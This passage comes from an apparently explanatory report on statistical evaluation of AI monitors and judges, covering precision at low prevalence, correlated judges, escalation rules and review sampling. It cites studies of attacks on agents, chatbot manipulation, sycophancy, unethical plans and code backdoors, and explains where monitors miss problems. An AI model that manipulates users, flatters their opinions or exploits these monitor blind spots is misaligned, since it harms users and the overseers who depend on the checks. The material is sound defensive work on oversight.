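|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of the agent's tool use | 77% | 19% | 7.6% | 203 |
| AlignmentCheck using Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 22% | 7.3% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck using Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% | 324 |

Despite an AUROC of 0.88, the statistical model raises twelve false alerts for each real attack it catches. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%.

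Precision also depends on which acceptable cases the monitor sees. Over a quarter of the acceptable cases in this test were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. At 2% prevalence, the statistical model's precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary acceptable cases and 3.9% with only hard ones. On a different set of recorded agent runs, AlignmentCheck using Claude caught 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 3.8% of acceptable cases, which would give a precision of 32% at the same prevalence. A company therefore needs to measure false alarms on its own traffic.

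Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, found a similar drop for judges that look for covert manipulation in chatbots' answers, such as undisclosed advertising. GPT-4.1 caught 99% of cases in one category, excessive caution that steers users away from legitimate questions. When half the answers were manipulative, 82% of its flags were correct. If only 5% were manipulative and its error rates stayed the same, about 19% of its flags would be correct.

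Lowering the threshold is more worthwhile for a monitor that raises almost no false alarms. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can tell from a plan's innocent-looking early steps that it will end in something unethical. GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the unethical plans but had a precision of 100%, so it could probably flag plans more readily without raising many false alarms.

### Better evidence and more specific checks

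If lowering the threshold would cause too many false alarms, the monitor has to get better at distinguishing problems from acceptable work. More complete evidence can reduce both misses and false alarms, as it did when Ghafouri's judges could see the record system's responses.

The limit that total variation distance sets on any monitor depends on the record the monitor receives. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) makes this point about checks that read only selected variables or counters from an agent's run. A company that summarises transcripts to save money may therefore remove the evidence its monitor needs.

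More specific instructions can help a monitor use its evidence. Ghafouri's judges already had the full record, so they improved only a little when a clinical safety checklist replaced a general instruction to check each step. Paired discrimination rose from 0.81 to 0.83 for faults that left the final answer unchanged, and from 0.59 to 0.65 for faults that changed it. The false alarm rate stayed at 6%.

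Srivastav and colleagues compared three kinds of instruction. Some judges knew which one of ten categories of manipulation to look for, some had definitions of all ten, and some had only a general description. The d′ values below are calculated from the average error rates:

| Judge | Instructions | Misses | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | One category | 12% | 10% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten | 9% | 29% | 1.9 |
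| GPT-4.1 | General | 20% | 19% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | One category | 18% | 11% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten | 18% | 21% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 27% | 10% | 1.9 |
| o3 | One category | 22% | 10% | 2.1 |
| o3 | All ten | 33% | 13% | 1.6 |
| o3 | General | 52% | 3% | 1.8 |

Naming the right category helped all three judges distinguish manipulative answers from acceptable ones. Listing ten categories made all three flag more answers, but it didn't make GPT-5.4 or o3 better at telling the two apart. Some apparent false alarms may be correct, because an answer could contain a different kind of manipulation from the one it was labelled with.

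A company could instead run ten separate checks, one for each category. But if each check independently flagged 10% of acceptable answers, together they would flag about 65% of those answers (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Xu works out when an additional check is worth its false alarms. Suppose a monitor runs the same request twice, with another customer's data changed, and compares certain details of the replies. Those details account for a share P of all leaks. Another detail accounts for a share p, and differs harmlessly between runs with probability q. Comparing that detail too improves balanced accuracy only if

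(P + p)(1 − q) > P

If P is 80% and p is 10%, the additional detail helps when q is 5% (0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855) but does harm when q is 20% (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). Balanced accuracy gives both error rates equal weight, so a company with few real leaks and many clean sessions would usually need a much lower q.

A monitor can lower q by comparing the values in replies instead of their exact wording. When Xu let the wording vary freely, monitors that compared only the values reached a balanced accuracy of 88% with two runs and 99% with four. Each additional run requires repeating the request.

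The same remedy, a second run and a comparison rule, was less reliable for catching models that agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. Balanced accuracy with the remedy ranged from 50% to 100% across seven monitors. The rule lowered GPT-4o's balanced accuracy from 99% to 89%. A company should test a remedy on each kind of problem it wants to catch.

If a check can be written as an exact rule, ordinary software may do it better than a language model, as Xu's 20-line program did. But a rule covers only the faults its author anticipated. Omissions in medical notes are hard to reduce to a rule, and even the best judges that Fox and colleagues tested missed most of them.

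### Do stronger models miss less?

A larger model may catch more problems only because it flags more readily. In Ghafouri's test, moving from the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model to the 120-billion-parameter version raised detection from 71% to 96%, but it also raised false alarms from 1% to 14%, so d′ stayed at about 2.8 to 2.9. The larger of two Qwen3 models did better on both measures. It caught 89% of faults instead of 87% and cut false alarms from 13% to 5%, so d′ rose from about 2.3 to 2.9.

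Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't always reduce misses. In *PreAct-Bench*, reasoning raised the miss rate of one Qwen3 model from 32% to 45% and that of a larger one from 27% to 52%. The smaller model's precision at 8% prevalence also rose, from 45% to 83%, so its extra misses came partly from more cautious flagging. The larger model's precision hardly changed, so its extra misses brought no clear benefit.

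In the missed cases, the models often relied on formal procedures or judged each step without accounting for where the steps were leading. Martin and Roger found that reasoning usually helped monitors of long transcripts, where the harmful action had already happened. Predicting a hidden goal from innocent-looking steps may require a different skill.

These studies did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Before paying for an upgrade, a company should compare the old and new models on the same cases at the same false-alarm rate.

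### Getting reports to someone who will act

A better model won't help when a monitor records a problem but nobody hears about it. The company can instead add headings to the monitor's report for problems that don't fit under the existing ones, or change the rule that decides which reports reach a person.

New headings make reports easier to find and sort. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a test of whether judges detect out-of-date rules, shows how to check that the headings work. Each finding names a clause and gives one reason from a fixed list, which includes "other". The study counts a catch only if both are right, and separately counts findings with the right clause but the wrong reason. A similar count for the ordering agent would have shown that its judge was filing order problems under "brand voice".

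But better headings alone would not have stopped any faulty conversations there, because the automatic gate never read the judge's scores or notes. The company first needed a new escalation rule. Sending every suspected bug to a person would have been expensive, and judging by how often human reviewers found defects, at most 35% of the escalated conversations would have contained one. Escalating only the conversations with notes about the cart or order confirmation would barely have reduced the number of reviews, since 52% of conversations have such notes.

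A company can test an escalation rule on notes it has already stored, without running the monitor again. For example, a rule that escalates any transcript in which the judge mentions a contradiction with the record would have caught the nine cases in which Ghafouri's judges noted a contradiction but still called the transcript safe. The rule would also escalate correct transcripts in which judges mention a contradiction, and Ghafouri did not measure how often that happens.

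### A different monitor or more copies of the same one?

Copies of one monitor cost little to set up but tend to repeat each other's mistakes. If k judges are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between nine judges was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. On 5.1% of the items, all nine were wrong. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.39).

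*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

Using varied monitors helps in some cases. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) cites earlier work on monitors that look for deliberate backdoors in code, in which three varied versions of one model gained 2.4 times as much as three identical copies. In Jha's own tests of 24 monitors, however, pairing models from different families caught no more backdoors than pairing models from the same family. Choosing monitors for low correlation did not beat using the single best one. Weak monitors often disagree because each makes its own mistakes, not because they catch different problems.

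Adding a different kind of monitor is more promising than pooling judges. Pooling all six of Ghafouri's judges raised paired discrimination to only about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge, but adding the rule-based checker to a majority vote of the judges raised detection from 87% to 97%. The checker also seems to add few flags. It flagged nine (1.5%) of the 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark's own grader had passed, and in all nine the agent had skipped a laboratory result it needed.

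If a company acts on a flag from either monitor, the second monitor adds most of its false alarms to the first one's. Suppose the company runs Monitor A at its higher threshold and adds a second monitor with a 1% false alarm rate. At 0.1% prevalence, Monitor A misses 300 problems in a million transcripts, and the second monitor adds about 10,000 false alarms. If the second monitor catches 30% of those misses, it adds about 110 false alarms for each extra problem caught, roughly half as many as lowering Monitor A's threshold would. If it tends to miss the same problems as Monitor A and catches only 10% of the 300, it adds about 330 for each extra problem caught, which is more than lowering the threshold would add.

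### Dividing limited review time

Extra flags reduce misses only if someone has time to read them. Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 of the million transcripts each week. If they choose among Monitor A's flags at random, they will find about 65 real problems at the higher threshold but only about 18 at the lower one. If they start with the highest scores, lowering the threshold makes no difference, because they never reach the added flags.

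The time reviewers should spend on unflagged transcripts depends on whether they want to find problems or count them. At Monitor A's higher threshold, 1,000 flagged transcripts contain about 65 problems, while 1,000 unflagged ones contain about 0.3. Reviewers who only want to find problems should therefore read just the flagged transcripts.

To estimate the total number of problems as precisely as possible, they should divide their readings in proportion to

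size of the group × √[p × (1 − p)]

where p is the share of the group that contains a problem. This is a standard result in survey statistics known as Neyman allocation. It gives about 87% of the readings to unflagged transcripts and 13% to flags. A company doesn't know p for the unflagged group in advance, so it has to start with a guess and adjust.

Most companies want both, so they need a compromise. If reviewers set aside 100 readings a week for random unflagged transcripts, they would find six or seven fewer of the 65 problems they could have found among the flags. If those readings turned up nothing for a year, the rule of three would put the number of misses below about 570 per million transcripts. This sampling could reveal a monitor that misses thousands of problems, but it can't measure a good one precisely.

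Reading random transcripts is also a slow way to notice that the monitor has broken. If it stopped flagging anything, reviewers who read 100 unflagged transcripts a week would need about 30 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing even one missed problem. Regularly planting test cases would reveal the failure much sooner, so the company could save larger random samples for when it changes its agents, monitor or filters.

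Reviewers should not know which transcripts the monitor flagged, at least in the portion used for measurement. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written medical notes, a doctor judged a shuffled mix of 21 errors that an automated system had accepted and nine that it had rejected, without knowing which were which. The doctor upheld 20 of the 21 accepted errors, a precision of 95%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

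The doctor stopped after 30 of the original pile's 45 items, but because the order was random, those 30 were still a random sample of the pile. A company could shuffle its own pile so that reviewers can stop when time runs out without distorting the result. But the study chose its rejected items from those that looked most serious, so they can't be used to estimate how many errors the system missed overall. That estimate requires a random sample of unflagged cases.

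Planting cases in the pile and giving reviewers balanced feedback on them might also keep reviewers from becoming too reluctant to report rare problems. Researchers have tested these remedies only on quick visual tasks, so a company should measure its reviewers' misses and false alarms before and after introducing either one.
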